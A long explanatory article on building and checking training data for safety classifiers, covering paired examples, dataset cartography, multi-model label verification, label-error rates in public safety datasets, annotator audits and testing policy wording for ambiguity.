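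The paper explains mathematically when pairs should help. Suppose that, near the starting point, a parabola approximates how each task's loss depends on a parameter. For one parameter taken alone, the best value for the two tasks together is

θ = (w·a·θ₁ + (1 − w)·b·θ₂) / (w·a + (1 − w)·b).

Here θ₁ is the best value for labelling single responses, θ₂ is the best value for comparing pairs, a and b are the steepness of the two parabolas, and w is the share of single responses in the training data. If a parameter hardly affects the comparison of pairs, b is close to zero and the parameter stays at θ₁. If b is large, the pairs help determine a value that the single responses left uncertain. The comparison should therefore depend only on whatever decides the label, which is why the two responses in a pair share a topic, length and style. The formula is an approximation, and Zangooei and colleagues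 use it only to support a conjecture about their own pairs.

### Edits that teach the wrong difference

Training on edited pairs can also teach a classifier to rely on keywords. Sen, Samory and colleagues (2022) tested BERT classifiers in *Counterfactually Augmented Data and Unintended Bias*, using posts that mention women or minority groups, some hateful or sexist and some harmless. Training on edited pairs raised the false positive rate from 16% to 37% for sexism and from 36% to 43% for hate speech. Editors often make a sexist post harmless by changing the word for women, so a classifier trained on many such edits may learn to treat the word itself as a sign of sexism.

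The pairs also cut the share of sexist posts that the classifier missed from 64% to 33%, so part of the change may just come from the classifier flagging more posts overall. A comparison at a fixed false positive rate would have shown whether the classifier was really worse. On HateCheck, a set of short test sentences, pairs cut the hate speech classifier's false positives from 24% to 8% and its misses from 35% to 13%. Mixing edits to the group's name with other edits, such as adding a negation, reduced the extra false positives.

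*An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data* (2021) describes the problem more generally. It represents a text as a list of features x with label y, and an edit as a change z, so that (x, y) becomes (x + z, −y). Ideally, z changes only features that decide the label. The problem arises when several features decide the label and the editors change only some of them. For example, an answer breaks the dose rule if it contains an amount and recommends that amount to this user. If every pair removes the amount and leaves the recommendation, recommendations appear equally often under both labels, so the pairs don't teach the classifier to use them. It will then flag any amount, including one in an explanation of a packet. Half of the pairs should therefore keep the amount and change who it is for.

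An edit meant to change an example's label may also fail to do so. In *People Make Better Edits* (Sen, Assenmacher and colleagues, 2023), an older model called Polyjuice had to rewrite "I do not like female engineering teachers". It replaced "engineering" with "managers". The result was just as sexist, but it entered the training data labelled as harmless. Human edits gave the best results on new datasets overall, with ChatGPT's close behind, but for sexism a mixture of human and machine edits worked best. Current models should fail less often than those of 2023, but the paper's advice to have people check the labels still seems sound.

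The changes don't have to be tiny. In *NeuroCounterfactuals*, Howard, Singer and colleagues (2022) used a model to make larger, more natural changes to reviews, and in some settings these worked better than minimal edits made by hand. For a chatbot's answers, natural wording probably matters more than staying close to the original text, as long as length and tone don't start to predict the label.

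### HaloGuard's twins

HaloGuard applies pairing to a whole policy. It judges users' prompts, not a chatbot's outputs, but the way its data was built is still a useful example. The developers divided their policy into 2,940 narrow subcategories, some harmful and some harmless. For each harmful one, they listed the words it shares with legitimate requests and the requests a classifier would most easily confuse with it. For arson, they listed the terms "accelerant" and "pour pattern", and requests to analyse fire investigation reports.

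Every harmful subcategory gets a benign counterpart on the same topic, with much of the same vocabulary but a legitimate purpose, such as journalism, law or detection. A generator writes a harmful prompt and its benign counterpart in a single call, imitating the style of a real prompt. The finished dataset has about 1.26 million prompts, of which 35% are harmful, 48% are harmless but close to the boundary, and 17% are everyday harmless prompts. A classifier trained without the boundary prompts may flag a question about fire forensics, while one trained without the everyday prompts may flag an ordinary request because it is oddly formatted or angrily worded.

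Several checks keep the twins comparable. Language models tend to write longer texts than requested, so the developers adjust the requested lengths and keep very short prompts from being expanded. One check compares each label with the content of the prompt, and another rejects or rewrites harmless prompts that have become usable instructions for causing harm. When a model translates a harmful prompt, a second model checks that the translation hasn't softened the request. In Amharic, this check rejected 29 of 30 translations that other checks and a manual review found accurate, and the developers switched it off for several African languages.

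Twins also affect how an operator should split its data. If a harmful prompt is in the training set and its twin is in the test set, the classifier has already seen the topic and most of the words. HaloGuard's developers therefore keep each pair, with all its variants and translations, in the same set.

The smaller HaloGuard model, with 0.8 billion parameters, averaged an F1 of 90.9% on seven public prompt benchmarks, compared with 87.0% for the best other open guard model. These results don't isolate the effect of pairing, because the developers never trained a version without the pairs. They also used prompts from the training sections of four of the benchmarks as style examples, which probably made those benchmarks easier. Their review classed 97% of the English false alarms it examined as genuine mistakes, so the pairs didn't solve the problem of false alarms as intended.

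False alarms were much more common in other languages. The 0.8-billion-parameter model flagged 68.5% of harmless prompts in Indic languages and 62.7% in Southeast Asian ones, against 16.2% in the group that consists mostly of European languages. A shortage of harmful examples, which the developers blame, doesn't explain the gap, because harmful examples made up 28.7% of the Indic data and 30.1% of the Southeast Asian data but only 26.7% of the European group's. Near-misses weren't scarce either, since boundary prompts made up 55.4% of the Indic data and 44.6% of the European group's. The quality of the translated examples may matter more here than their number.

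To adapt the method for outputs, an operator would have to vary what the answer does instead of what the user wants. For example, two users may ask for a dose for the same innocent reason, but only an answer that gives the dose breaks the rule.

### Watching the classifier learn

An operator can measure difficulty by recording the classifier's scores while it trains. Swayamdipta, Schwartz and colleagues (2020), in *Dataset Cartography*, save the probability that the model gives to each example's assigned label after every epoch (one pass through the training data). With E epochs and probabilities p₁ to p_E, they calculate

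confidence μ = (1/E) Σ p_e and variability σ = √((1/E) Σ (p_e − μ)²).

The table shows invented figures for three of the knee answers over five epochs. In the last row, someone has wrongly labelled the explanation of the box as violating.

| Answer and assigned label | Probability of that label | μ | σ |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Take 400 mg", violating | 0.85, 0.95, 0.98, 0.99, 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| "I'd stick with it", violating | 0.30, 0.75, 0.40, 0.85, 0.60 | 0.58 | 0.21 |
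| "The 400 mg on the box", violating (wrong) | 0.05, 0.04, 0.08, 0.06, 0.07 | 0.06 | 0.01 |

Examples with high confidence and low variability are easy. The paper calls examples with high variability ambiguous, meaning that this model's predictions for them keep changing during training, although people may find the labels obvious. Examples with low confidence and low variability are ones the model almost never gets right, often because the label is wrong.

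Swayamdipta and colleagues tested which training examples are most useful by training RoBERTa-large on different thirds of WinoGrande, a dataset of about 40,000 sentences in which a model chooses the word that fills a blank. They measured accuracy on WinoGrande and on a separate dataset.

| Training data | WinoGrande | Separate collection |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | 79.7% | 86.0% |
| Random third | 73.3% | 85.6% |
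| Third with highest confidence | 69.4% | 83.9% |
| Third with lowest confidence | 77.9% | 87.2% |
| Third with highest variability | 78.7% | 87.6% |

Training on the most variable third of the examples gave better results on the separate collection than training on the full dataset, and easy examples were less useful than random ones. Low-confidence examples were nearly as useful as the variable ones, so low confidence alone doesn't prove that a label is wrong. However, WinoGrande's labels had been carefully checked, and the low-confidence examples in a synthetic dataset would probably contain many more errors if nobody had checked that they matched the requested labels.

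To detect errors, the researchers flipped the labels of 1% of the examples, retrained the model, and used the resulting confidence scores to train a simple detector. They then relabelled a sample by hand without seeing the original labels. Of the examples the detector flagged, 67% in WinoGrande and 76% in SNLI, a collection of sentence pairs, were mislabelled or too ambiguous to label. Among unflagged examples, the figures were 13% and 4%. Deleting every flagged example would therefore remove some correct but difficult ones, so it is better to have someone read the flagged examples.

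Pointwise V-information is a related measure that needs no record of the training run. *Understanding Dataset Difficulty with V-Usable Information* (2021) compares it with confidence and variability. The score is log₂ of the probability that a trained model gives the label when it sees the text, minus log₂ of the probability from a model trained without any text. If the model without text gives the label "violating" a probability of 0.5 and the model with text gives it 0.9, the score is 0.85 bits. If the model with text gives it 0.1, the score is −2.3 bits, and the label is worth rechecking. Sen and colleagues compared human and machine edits and found low scores for edits by Polyjuice and Flan-T5. They traced many of these scores to changes too small to alter the label.

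Both measures often miss errors that follow a pattern. If a generator softens every requested dose but the answers are still labelled as violations, the classifier soon learns the pattern and predicts the wrong labels with high confidence. Violations that it recognises by the generator's style will look easy too. Someone should also read a sample of the examples that are easiest for the classifier.

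### How many hard examples?

Hard examples alone may not be enough to train on. When Swayamdipta and colleagues trained a model on only the most variable 17% of WinoGrande, about 6,800 examples, it did no better than guessing, although it could learn from a random sample of the same size. When they replaced a tenth of the variable examples with easy ones, the model learned and did better on WinoGrande than it had with the random sample. Replacing too many lowered accuracy again, and they call finding the best balance an open problem. A similar failure may explain why Google's 1.8-billion-parameter model gained so little from a few hundred confusable advertisements while the larger model improved, although that study didn't test this.

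HaloGuard's developers report no comparison with other mixtures, so its proportions are a design choice. *MOSAIC* (2026), which trained a chatbot to refuse only certain categories of request, is a loose analogy. Adding examples that the chatbot should not refuse stopped helping much once there were as many of them as examples that it should refuse. The paper concludes that the detail in the training signal mattered more than the number of such examples. For a policy classifier, this suggests choosing near-misses that match observed false alarms instead of just generating more near-misses.

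An operator can test the mix of easy and hard examples on its own data by training classifiers on sets of equal size in which, say, 10%, 30% and 50% of each class is hard. It can then compare their recall on real outputs at the same false positive rate. The percentage of hard examples should be the same in both classes. If all the violations are blunt and all the subtle answers comply, the classifier can learn that subtle wording means compliance and pass a violation such as "Since yesterday's amount helped, I'd stick with it."

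## How can labels be checked before training?

When a language model writes a training example, the example starts out with the label that was requested, even if the text doesn't fit it. The risk of a wrong label is greatest for borderline examples, which are also the ones an operator most wants. For example, a model asked for an answer that comes close to giving a dose but still complies with the medical policy might write: "I can't tell you how much to take, though one more tablet tonight wouldn't hurt." That answer gives a dose, but it would enter the training set labelled as compliant.

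The usual remedy is to have a model check each label and to discard the examples that fail. Suppose 300 of 1,000 borderline examples have the wrong label. A checker that is right 90% of the time accepts 630 of the 700 correctly labelled examples and 30 of the 300 mislabelled ones, so 30 of the 660 accepted examples, or 4.5%, are mislabelled. If the checker shares the generator's mistakes and passes 60% of the wrong labels, it accepts 180 mislabelled examples instead of 30, and they make up 22% of the accepted set.

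More generally, let e be the share of wrong labels at the start, m the share of wrong labels that the checker passes, and k the share of right labels that it passes. The share of wrong labels after the check is

em / (em + (1 − e)k).

Raising the poor checker's k from 90% to 100% would reduce the errors only from 22% to 20%, while halving its m would reduce them to 12.5%. The acceptance rate doesn't measure m. The poor checker accepts 810 examples and the good one 660, so an operator who picked the checker with the higher acceptance rate would pick the poor one.

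### BARRED's debate

*BARRED* (April 2026) describes a five-step method for producing training data from a task description and a few unlabelled texts, without human labels.

1. A model lists the dimensions that could affect the verdict, such as where in a conversation the violation appears.
2. For each dimension, the model lists many possible cases and estimates how likely each one is, which brings up unusual cases as well as typical ones.
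3. A program picks a dimension, a case and a label at random. The generator writes a borderline example to match, along with its reasons for the label.
4. An advocate defends the requested label and never changes its position. Two judges give their own verdicts, one with instructions to favour recall and the other with instructions to be strict. If they don't both agree with the label, they read the other responses and vote once more.
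5. If both judges support the label after either round, the example enters the training set. Otherwise the generator gets their objections and rewrites the text for the same label. After a set number of failures, the program discards the example.

GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model, plays every role. The developers generated 1,000 examples for each of four tasks.

A generated conversation can clearly contradict the label requested for it. In one example, the program requested a conversation that complied with a rule against revealing employees' GPS coordinates, but the generator wrote one in which the chatbot gives the coordinates of three named technicians. Both judges objected in both rounds. In the rewritten version, the chatbot refuses and gives the coordinates of two service centres instead, which makes the conversation a useful near-miss.

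The developers trained classifiers on three versions of the data to test how much checking helped. On human-labelled test examples, accuracy was 85% with the debate, 58% with no verification and 53% with self-revision, in which a single model criticises and rewrites its own text. On synthetic test examples, the figures were 99%, 65% and 65%. The human-labelled test sets were roughly balanced between the classes, so 58% is not far above guessing. They had only 112 to 200 examples each, so the gap between 58% and 53% could be due to chance, but the gap between 85% and 58% is far too large for that. The paper doesn't name the task or the model behind these figures.

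The comparison doesn't show that the debate itself produced the gain, because removing verification also removed the filtering and the rewriting. The paper also doesn't include a version in which a separate judge checks each label once, without an advocate or a second round. That simpler check might have achieved most of the gain at a lower cost.

The debated labels seem to be at least as good as GPT-5-mini's direct verdicts. An open 14-billion-parameter model trained on the debated labels scored 85% on human-labelled health texts, while GPT-5-mini scored 73% when prompted directly. On the other three tasks, the two models scored within two points of each other. The developers work at Plurai, a company that sells such systems, and they adapted and extended the test sets themselves, so an independent replication would be useful.

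### Can the advocate talk the judges into a wrong label?

The advocate argues for the requested label even when that label is wrong, and an example passes as soon as both judges agree with the label. A judge that correctly rejects a wrong label in the first round but accepts it in the second can therefore let an error through.

The published examples show judges changing their verdicts for good reasons. In one, the chatbot explains what a vaccine adjuvant is. The more lenient judge first labelled this health advice but changed its verdict after reading that the answer recommends nothing. In another, a judge agreed with the advocate and approved a research plan, then changed its verdict when the other judge pointed out that the plan relied on a tool missing from the permitted list. In the example of the technicians' coordinates, both judges kept their verdicts against an advocate that was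 plainly wrong.

A few chosen examples can't show how often persuasion goes wrong. In the plan-checking task, more than 30% of 1,350 debates involved some disagreement, either between the judges or between them and the requested label. The paper doesn't report how many of the labels accepted after a change of verdict were correct. A person verified every example in test sets made by a similar procedure, so the developers could probably have estimated this, but they don't say how many labels that person overturned. An operator could estimate the error rate by having someone label 100 examples that passed in the first round and 100 that passed only after a judge changed its verdict.

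The debate can also reject good examples. In one compliant text, the chatbot describes the types of infectious conjunctivitis and their typical symptoms. One judge argued that such details can influence health decisions, and the judges were still split after two rounds. The generator then removed the symptoms, leaving a much vaguer answer that was clearly not advice. A classifier for the medical policy, which allows general health information, would have learned more from the original. In another example, for a rule about users who repeat themselves three times, the generator deleted one of three similar questions. If many rewrites work like this, the accepted examples will have cleaner labels but be easier to classify.

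### How much is agreement between models worth?

Two judges are a better safeguard if they make different mistakes. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured how often models from different companies err on the same items. The nine models, from seven families, had to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The correct answer was the majority view of 100 people. If k is the number of judges and φ the average correlation between the errors of any two, the panel is worth

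n = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

independent votes. The correlation was 0.391, so the nine judges were worth 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391), or about 2.2. By the same formula, two judges are worth 1.4, and even an unlimited number would be worth only 2.6.

All nine models agreed on 319 of the 1,000 items, and they were right on 90.9% of those. Independent judges of the same accuracy would almost never have all agreed on a wrong answer. The panel was right on 72.0% of all items, and its best member on 71.8%. On two other datasets, the best member beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 percentage points.

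Kohli's models are now old, and Kohli deliberately included many items on which people disagree, so unanimous verdicts on clear policy violations are probably more reliable than those in Kohli's study. But BARRED's judges are probably less independent than Kohli's, because they are all the same model with different instructions, and that model also wrote the text they judge.

Disagreement between models is still useful for deciding which labels people should check. Mo, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Triaging Threats to Specialized Guardrails*, used it to build GuardZoo, a collection of 32,460 conversations from nine existing safety datasets. Small models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic each labelled every conversation as safe or unsafe and chose from 15 categories of violation. The researchers kept the labels where all three models agreed on both points, which covered 20,133 conversations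 (62%). Human annotators labelled the remaining 12,327 using the category definitions and standard examples. The researchers reviewed a pilot batch of 200 conversations themselves, sent back work with many errors, and later had samples of new labels inspected every day.

This division of labour saves a lot of human time, but it concentrates human checking on cases where the models disagreed. Mo and colleagues call GuardZoo human-annotated, although models alone assigned most of the labels, and they report no error rate for those. If 9% were wrong, as in Kohli's unanimous verdicts, there would be about 1,800 errors. The real figure may be much lower, since three models are less likely to agree by chance on a whole set of categories. Having people label a few hundred of the unanimous cases would give an estimate of the error rate.

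In *Guarding with Judgment* (2026), which covers requests that combine text with images, two annotators first label each example independently. A model then flags further cases for review, including some on which the annotators agreed. For each dispute, a lead reviewer and another model propose resolutions, and three uninvolved annotators vote on the final label. This procedure can catch mistakes that both original annotators made, but it needs two human labels for every example and up to four more people for every dispute, which few operators could afford for a large training set.

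### Relabelling with a stronger model

A checker can also replace doubtful labels instead of discarding the examples. In *Protect*, Avinash, Pareek and Hada (2025) did this for a set of classifiers sold by their company, FutureAGI. They gathered public and private data on toxicity, sexism, privacy and prompt injection, and found that many of the original labels relied on keywords. They asked Gemini 2.5 Pro, then one of Google's leading models, to reason about each item, explain its verdict and propose a label. They then read samples of the proposed changes and refined the process over several rounds.

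The teacher model disagreed with 20.9% of the labels on 48,218 texts. It changed 9,738 texts from violating to compliant and only 341 the other way. This imbalance is plausible because keyword labels would produce many false violations. But a teacher that missed real violations would produce the same pattern, and its labels would train the classifier to miss similar ones. Avinash and colleagues were more cautious with images. They kept every original violating label and used the teacher only to add new ones, rejecting its proposals to change 2,104 images from violating to compliant.

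The paper doesn't report how many label changes people read or how many they reversed. The relabelled texts also include the test sets, so a classifier trained on Gemini's labels scores higher when it repeats Gemini's mistakes.

### Errors that pass from one label to the next

Many developers train on labels that others produced, which can be less reliable than they look. *WildGuard* (2024) describes a training set of 86,759 items that is widely used for safety classifiers. Its developers had several models write a refusal and a compliant answer to each prompt. GPT-4 then labelled the answers, and the developers recategorised any that didn't match the request. In an audit of 500 items, GPT-4's labels matched the majority of human annotators on 92% of items for harm in the prompt and 95% for refusals, but only 82% for harm in the response.

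That last label is the one that matters for judging outputs. If the audit is representative, the human majority would reject the response label on about 6,400 of the 35,642 synthetic prompt-and-answer pairs this process produced. Not all of these are clear errors, because people also disagree with each other about harm in responses. On the separate test set, three annotators reached a kappa of only 0.50 on that question, using a version of the measure for more than two labellers.

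In *GLiGuard*, Zaratiana, Newhauser and colleagues (2026) trained a classifier with 0.3 billion parameters on this data. They described the labels as human-annotated and used them unchanged, although GPT-4 had supplied most of them. To add harm categories, they gave GPT-4.1 each item labelled unsafe, along with its label, and asked it to choose one of 14 categories. They automatically marked items labelled safe as "benign", without showing them to the model.

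This second step can't correct the first. If an answer that gives instructions for fraud is labelled "safe", it also gets the label "benign" without further review. If a harmless answer is labelled "unsafe", GPT-4.1 has to assign it one of 14 harm categories, which include "other". Either way, the item has two labels that seem to confirm each other, although one was derived from the other. A safer design would give GPT-4.1 the text without the label and allow "benign" as an answer, so that each mismatch would point to a possible error.

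The finished classifier flags a text if either its safety verdict or its harm category indicates a problem. On responses, adding the harm category to the safety verdict left the average F1 at 82.7%, with a gain on one benchmark and small losses on three. This is consistent with the harm category adding little information, though there may be other reasons.

### How many labels are wrong in public safety data?

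Published estimates of the share of labels that are wrong range from almost nothing to more than a fifth. In *Unmasking and Improving Data Credibility*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2023) applied an error-finding program called Docta to 11 datasets built from public safety benchmarks, including a large collection of online comments. *Guardian-as-an-Advisor* (2026) reports a much smaller check of its own training set, GuardSet, in which two computer science students reviewed 128 items.

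| Labels | Check | Labels in dispute |
|---|---|---|
| GuardSet (*Guardian-as-an-Advisor*) | Two people, 128 items | 0% and 0.8% |
| 11 safety datasets (Zhu and colleagues) | Docta | 6.2% on average |
| Harm in responses (*WildGuard*) | Human votes on 500 items | 18% |
| Text collection (Avinash and colleagues) | Gemini 2.5 Pro, 48,218 texts | 20.9% |

For comparison, *Data filtering methods for training language models* (2026) cites an average label error rate of 3.4% in the test sets of ten popular datasets, most of them unrelated to safety. Correcting those errors changed how models ranked on the test sets.

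The rows measure different things, so they don't show that one dataset is cleaner than another. Even a perfect score on 128 items is consistent with an error rate of up to about 3%. GuardSet's reviewers also checked whether each label matched its written explanation, and a plausible explanation can make a wrong label easier to accept. In the Gemini figure, every disagreement counts as a correction. Docta's average probably includes some correct labels flagged as errors and leaves out some real errors.

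Developers can also find bad labels by reading the cases that their classifier seems to get wrong. Zaratiana and colleagues found a benchmark prompt asking for a hit man that was labelled "safe", and one asking for the driving licence number of Frodo Baggins, a fictional character, that was labelled "unsafe". Some "unsafe" items were fragments such as "Yes, that is the one", which annotators had judged as part of a longer conversation. Developers who read only these cases will miss wrong labels that the classifier agrees with, and correcting only the labels they find would inflate the classifier's score.

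### Random errors and systematic errors

The damage from wrong labels depends more on whether they follow a pattern than on how many there are. Na flipped randomly chosen training labels for LeanGuard, the 395-million-parameter classifier from the paper on reasoning guards. F1 fell from 83.0% with the original labels to 82.2% with 10% flipped, 81.5% with 20% and 80.6% with 30%, a loss of about 0.8 points for every 10% of labels flipped. T5, a smaller model with a different design, lost 1.55 points per 10%.

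Some algebra explains why the loss is so small. Suppose a share p of the answers of some kind really are violations, and random errors flip a share η of all labels. The share that carry a violating label is then

(1 − η)p + η(1 − p) = η + (1 − 2η)p.

As long as η is below one half, this exceeds 0.5 exactly when p does. A classifier with enough data will therefore still put most answers on the correct side of 0.5, but its scores will be closer together. With 30% of labels flipped, a certain violation should score 0.7 and a certainly compliant answer 0.3, so an operator who kept a threshold of 0.9 would flag nothing.

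Labelling errors that affect only one class shift the classifier's decision boundary. Suppose labellers miss 30% of violations but never mark a compliant answer as a violation. An answer with probability p of being a violation will then be labelled as one with probability 0.7p, which exceeds 0.5 only when p is above 0.71. With a threshold of 0.5, the classifier will let through some answers that are more likely than not to be violations. Lowering the threshold to 0.35 would correct this, provided the labellers miss every kind of violation equally often.

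No threshold helps when the wrong labels are concentrated in one kind of content, as they are when a generator softens the violations it was asked to write. If 50 of 1,000 training examples are cautious answers labelled "violating", 5% of the labels are wrong, half the rate in Na's mildest test. But if the set contains hardly any other cautious answers, the classifier will confidently flag cautious answers as violations.

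Language models make this second kind of error more often than random labelling would, because a model that misreads a rule misreads it the same way each time. This may explain why BARRED's classifier scored 27 points lower with unverified labels, while LeanGuard lost only 2.5 points when 30% of its labels were flipped. The comparison is loose, since LeanGuard had about 127,000 training examples and BARRED's classifiers had 1,000, all borderline. Random errors do more harm in small datasets, where there are fewer correct examples to outweigh them. Na tested only random flips, and each result seems to come from a single training run, so the finding shouldn't reassure an operator whose labels all come from one model.

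### Using the classifier to find wrong labels

To find labelling errors in OpenAI's 2022 moderation project, Markov and colleagues periodically split the training data into two halves, trained a model on each, and had it score the other half. They flagged every example where the prediction disagreed with the label, then audited a random portion of the flagged examples. If more than 30% of the audited examples had wrong labels, they sent every flagged example back for relabelling. This threshold avoids relabelling thousands of texts when most are correctly labelled but hard to classify.

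Confident Learning treats a label as wrong if a model trained on other data confidently predicts a different class. *Data filtering methods for training language models* compares this method with dataset cartography.

Checking labels may not require training separate models. *Benchmarking noisy label detection methods* (Pickler, Kamassury and Silva, 2025) compared many ways of finding label errors in image and tabular data. Scoring examples with models that weren't trained on them consistently helped only Confident Learning. The most reliable method averages the model's probabilities over all the epochs of an ordinary training run, then subtracts the assigned class's average from the highest average among the other classes. With only two classes, this ranks examples in the same order as the average confidence μ from dataset cartography, so an operator who already records μ needs no further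 training runs. It's not yet clear whether the finding holds for text.

All these methods work best on random errors. Like dataset cartography, they can miss errors that follow a pattern, because models trained on either half of the data learn the same mistake. Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *A Data-Centric Framework for Detecting and Correcting Corrupted Labels*, measured this weakness by planting wrong labels in image datasets and repairing them with two versions of Docta, which compares each label with those of the most similar examples. After the repair, about 10% of labels were still wrong when the errors were random, compared with 23 to 28% when the errors depended on the class or the image itself. Docta's estimate for the safety datasets may therefore have missed many systematic errors.

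Nguyen and colleagues propose a method that also models how errors arise. For a text x with the recorded label ỹ, it chooses the label y that maximises

P(y | x) · P(ỹ | x, y).

The first factor is how likely y is, given the text. The second is how likely a text of this kind, with true label y, is to receive the recorded label. For example, if cautious answers are often mislabelled "violating", the second factor makes the program more likely to change that label on a cautious answer. On the images, this method left 5% of labels wrong when the errors were random and 7 to 10% when they were systematic.

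Results on other data show why an operator shouldn't let a program overwrite labels unsupervised. In a set of clickbait headlines with 20% of the labels wrong, the new method reduced the errors to 1.7%. In a set of computer code it left 19.9%, which is no real improvement, and the two versions of Docta roughly doubled the errors, to 39% and 43%. A repair program can correct labels only if it can do the task itself, and it is hard to know in advance whether it can for a new policy.

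### Auditing the people who label

Human labels need checking as well, but when violations are rare, agreement on randomly chosen texts is a poor measure of an annotator, just as accuracy is a poor measure of a classifier. For each category, Markov and colleagues therefore sampled 10 texts that annotators had labelled as violating and 10 that the current model had given a probability above 50%. The first sample reveals texts that annotators wrongly labelled as violating, and the second shows violations they missed. They then calculated the annotators' F1 score, treating the auditor's labels as correct.

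Suppose the auditor confirms 8 of the 10 texts labelled as violating. The auditor also finds 7 violations among the 10 high-scoring texts. The annotators had marked 5 of those 7 as violating, and none of the 3 texts that complied. In total, they marked 13 violations correctly, marked 2 texts wrongly and missed 2 violations, so precision, recall and F1 are all 87%. Separate scores for each category show where annotators need retraining. The researchers also met regularly with annotators to discuss disputed cases and added examples to the written instructions, because some disagreements came from the policy rather than carelessness.

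Across OpenAI's eight categories, one round of this audit takes only 160 texts. Samples of 10 can reveal a serious problem but can't measure it. If the auditor rejects 2 of 10 labels, the true error rate could be from about 3% to 56%. The high-scoring sample also excludes violations that the current model scores below 50%, so if the annotator and the model both fail to recognize "I'd stick with it" as a dose, the audit would never catch the mistake. Adding texts that a different model flagged would catch some of these missed violations.

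## When is the policy itself the cause of a wrong label?

An audit can correct a label only if the policy gives the text one correct label. When two labellers disagree about an answer, one of them may have made a slip, the policy may not settle the case, or one of the labels may come from a different policy. The medical chatbot provides an example of each:

- A labeller working quickly passes "I'd have two with breakfast and two with dinner" because it doesn't contain "mg". This is a slip, since the policy clearly forbids the answer.
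- "The leaflet lists one or two tablets up to three times a day for adults" is the answer that the dose rule left unsettled, so two careful labellers can still disagree about it.
- A public dataset comes from a project that banned every mention of a dose. Its labellers correctly marked "The 400 mg on the box is the amount in each tablet" as violating, but the answer complies with the medical policy.

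Adding labellers reduces only the errors caused by slips. If each labeller independently gets a clear case wrong 10% of the time, a majority of three is wrong 2.8% of the time and a majority of five 0.9%. But suppose 55% of all labellers would call the leaflet answer violating. A panel of five would then call it violating 59% of the time, so similar answers would often get opposite labels. A panel of 101 would be more consistent, calling it violating about 84% of the time, but its majority would show only which reading is more popular. If all the labellers apply the ban on mentioning doses, they will agree on a label that is wrong for the medical policy, however many of them there are.

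Voting doesn't correct a mistake that many labellers make. Oesterling, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability*, studied 350 chatbot conversations that 123 people had each rated. For each person, they fitted a short set of rules that predicts the ratings from what a conversation contains, such as the chatbot changing the subject. They then looked for rules that were missing from a similar set fitted to experts' labels. The task was to judge only the chatbot's response, but some people had marked a conversation unsafe whenever the user wrote something harmful, a mistake that clearer instructions would fix.

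Other differences came from gaps in the instructions. Some people marked a response unsafe when the chatbot deflected a harmful remark instead of rejecting it, and the instructions didn't settle whether deflection was enough. College-educated raters labelled a suggestion of tea for a cough unsafe, while those with a high school education or less labelled it safe. The medical policy would cause similar disagreement because it doesn't define "treatment". Oesterling and colleagues point out that clarifying such wording often means choosing between people's values.

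### Binocular labelling

Chakrabarti and colleagues developed a six-step method, called binocular labelling, to find unclear policy wording before it produces thousands of doubtful labels. They needed it because CoPE's training relies on policies that give each text one right answer.

1. People draft a policy.
2. A language model rewrites the draft, changing as many words as it can while keeping the meaning, format and length. Someone lightly corrects the result.
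3. An automated labelling tool, in this case one built on GPT-4, labels the same texts under both versions.
4. The team sets aside every text that got the same label twice and reads only the mismatches. For each mismatch, it keeps the label that better fits the original draft.
5. The team revises the draft, using the mismatches and the tool's explanations to find the unclear passages.
6. The process starts again with the new draft. It stops when the F1 between the two sets of labels is above 0.9.

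People then settle the remaining discrepancies by hand.

The medical policy allows general health information, but "general" could mean either that the information isn't about this user or that it isn't detailed. Suppose the model rewrites the sentence as "Broad facts about health are permitted", which favours the second meaning. The tool might pass the leaflet answer under the draft but flag it under the rewrite. The table gives invented figures for 1,000 answers.

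| Round | Flagged under the draft | Flagged under the rewritten version | Flagged under both | Mismatches | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 120 | 80 | 60 | 73% |
| 2 | 90 | 92 | 85 | 12 | 93% |

In the first round, the team reads 60 answers instead of 1,000 and finds that 45 of them quote a number from a leaflet or packet. It decides to allow these and replaces the vague sentence with "Information that is the same for every reader is allowed, including printed doses, unless the answer tells the user to follow them." In the second round, F1 passes the threshold. Raw agreement was already 94% in the first round, so it would have given little sign of a problem.

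### What two wordings can't reveal

Nobody reads the answers that get the same label under both versions, so errors common to both survive. If the labelling tool looks for numbers, it will pass "Since yesterday's amount helped, I'd stick with it", which contains none, under any wording of the dose rule. The final review by hand also covers only discrepancies, so it won't catch these errors. Even Kohli's nine models sometimes agreed on a wrong answer, and here a single tool produces both labels. An operator should therefore also read some of the answers whose labels match. In the first round above, these could be 40 of the 80 answers flagged twice and 100 of the 860 passed twice.

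A mismatch doesn't prove that the policy is unclear, either. In *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?*, Weng, Feng and Xie (2026) had language models judge logs of AI agents' actions under reworded policies. Three people certified that the rewordings kept the meaning. Running the same prompt again changed between 0.7% and 6.8% of verdicts, and rewording the policy changed up to 9.1 percentage points more than that. The largest effect came from moving the exceptions into a separate section at the front.

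These changes were also a poor guide to which cases were ambiguous. For the four small models in the main test, 18 to 43% of the changed verdicts came from rewordings that kept the meaning, on clear cases, which people had labelled the same way under strict and lenient standards. Half of the main sample were clear cases and three of the five kinds of rewording kept the meaning, so evenly scattered changes would have given about 30%. A much stronger model, GPT-5.6-sol, changed no more verdicts after rewording than after a rerun, but 31% of its changes also came from meaning-preserving rewordings on clear cases. An operator can measure this noise by labelling the texts twice under the same draft before trying a second wording.

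Some rewordings also change the meaning by accident. Weng and colleagues made limited edits, and their annotators accepted 97% of them on the first attempt. Chakrabarti and colleagues asked for as many changes as possible and corrected mainly formatting and odd word choices, so more of their rewordings may have changed the meaning.

A more basic weakness of the stopping rule is that it rewards consistency even when the policy is bad. A ban on every answer containing "mg" would produce almost perfect agreement, but it would also forbid the explanation of the box. Chakrabarti and colleagues say that whether a policy is wise doesn't matter for CoPE's training, but it matters to an operator. They define a clear policy as one that independent human readers apply with an F1 of at least 0.9. However, the procedure measures how well one tool agrees with itself, and they report no figure for human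 readers.

### Policies that need judgement

The 0.9 threshold may exclude policies that can't be reduced to explicit criteria. Chakrabarti and colleagues concede that highly subjective categories may not reach it. They also avoided rules that depend on whether a claim is true or what its author intended, both of which matter in many chatbot policies. They argue that the limit may be valuable in itself, because policy writers have to state their criteria instead of assuming that everyone shares their judgement.

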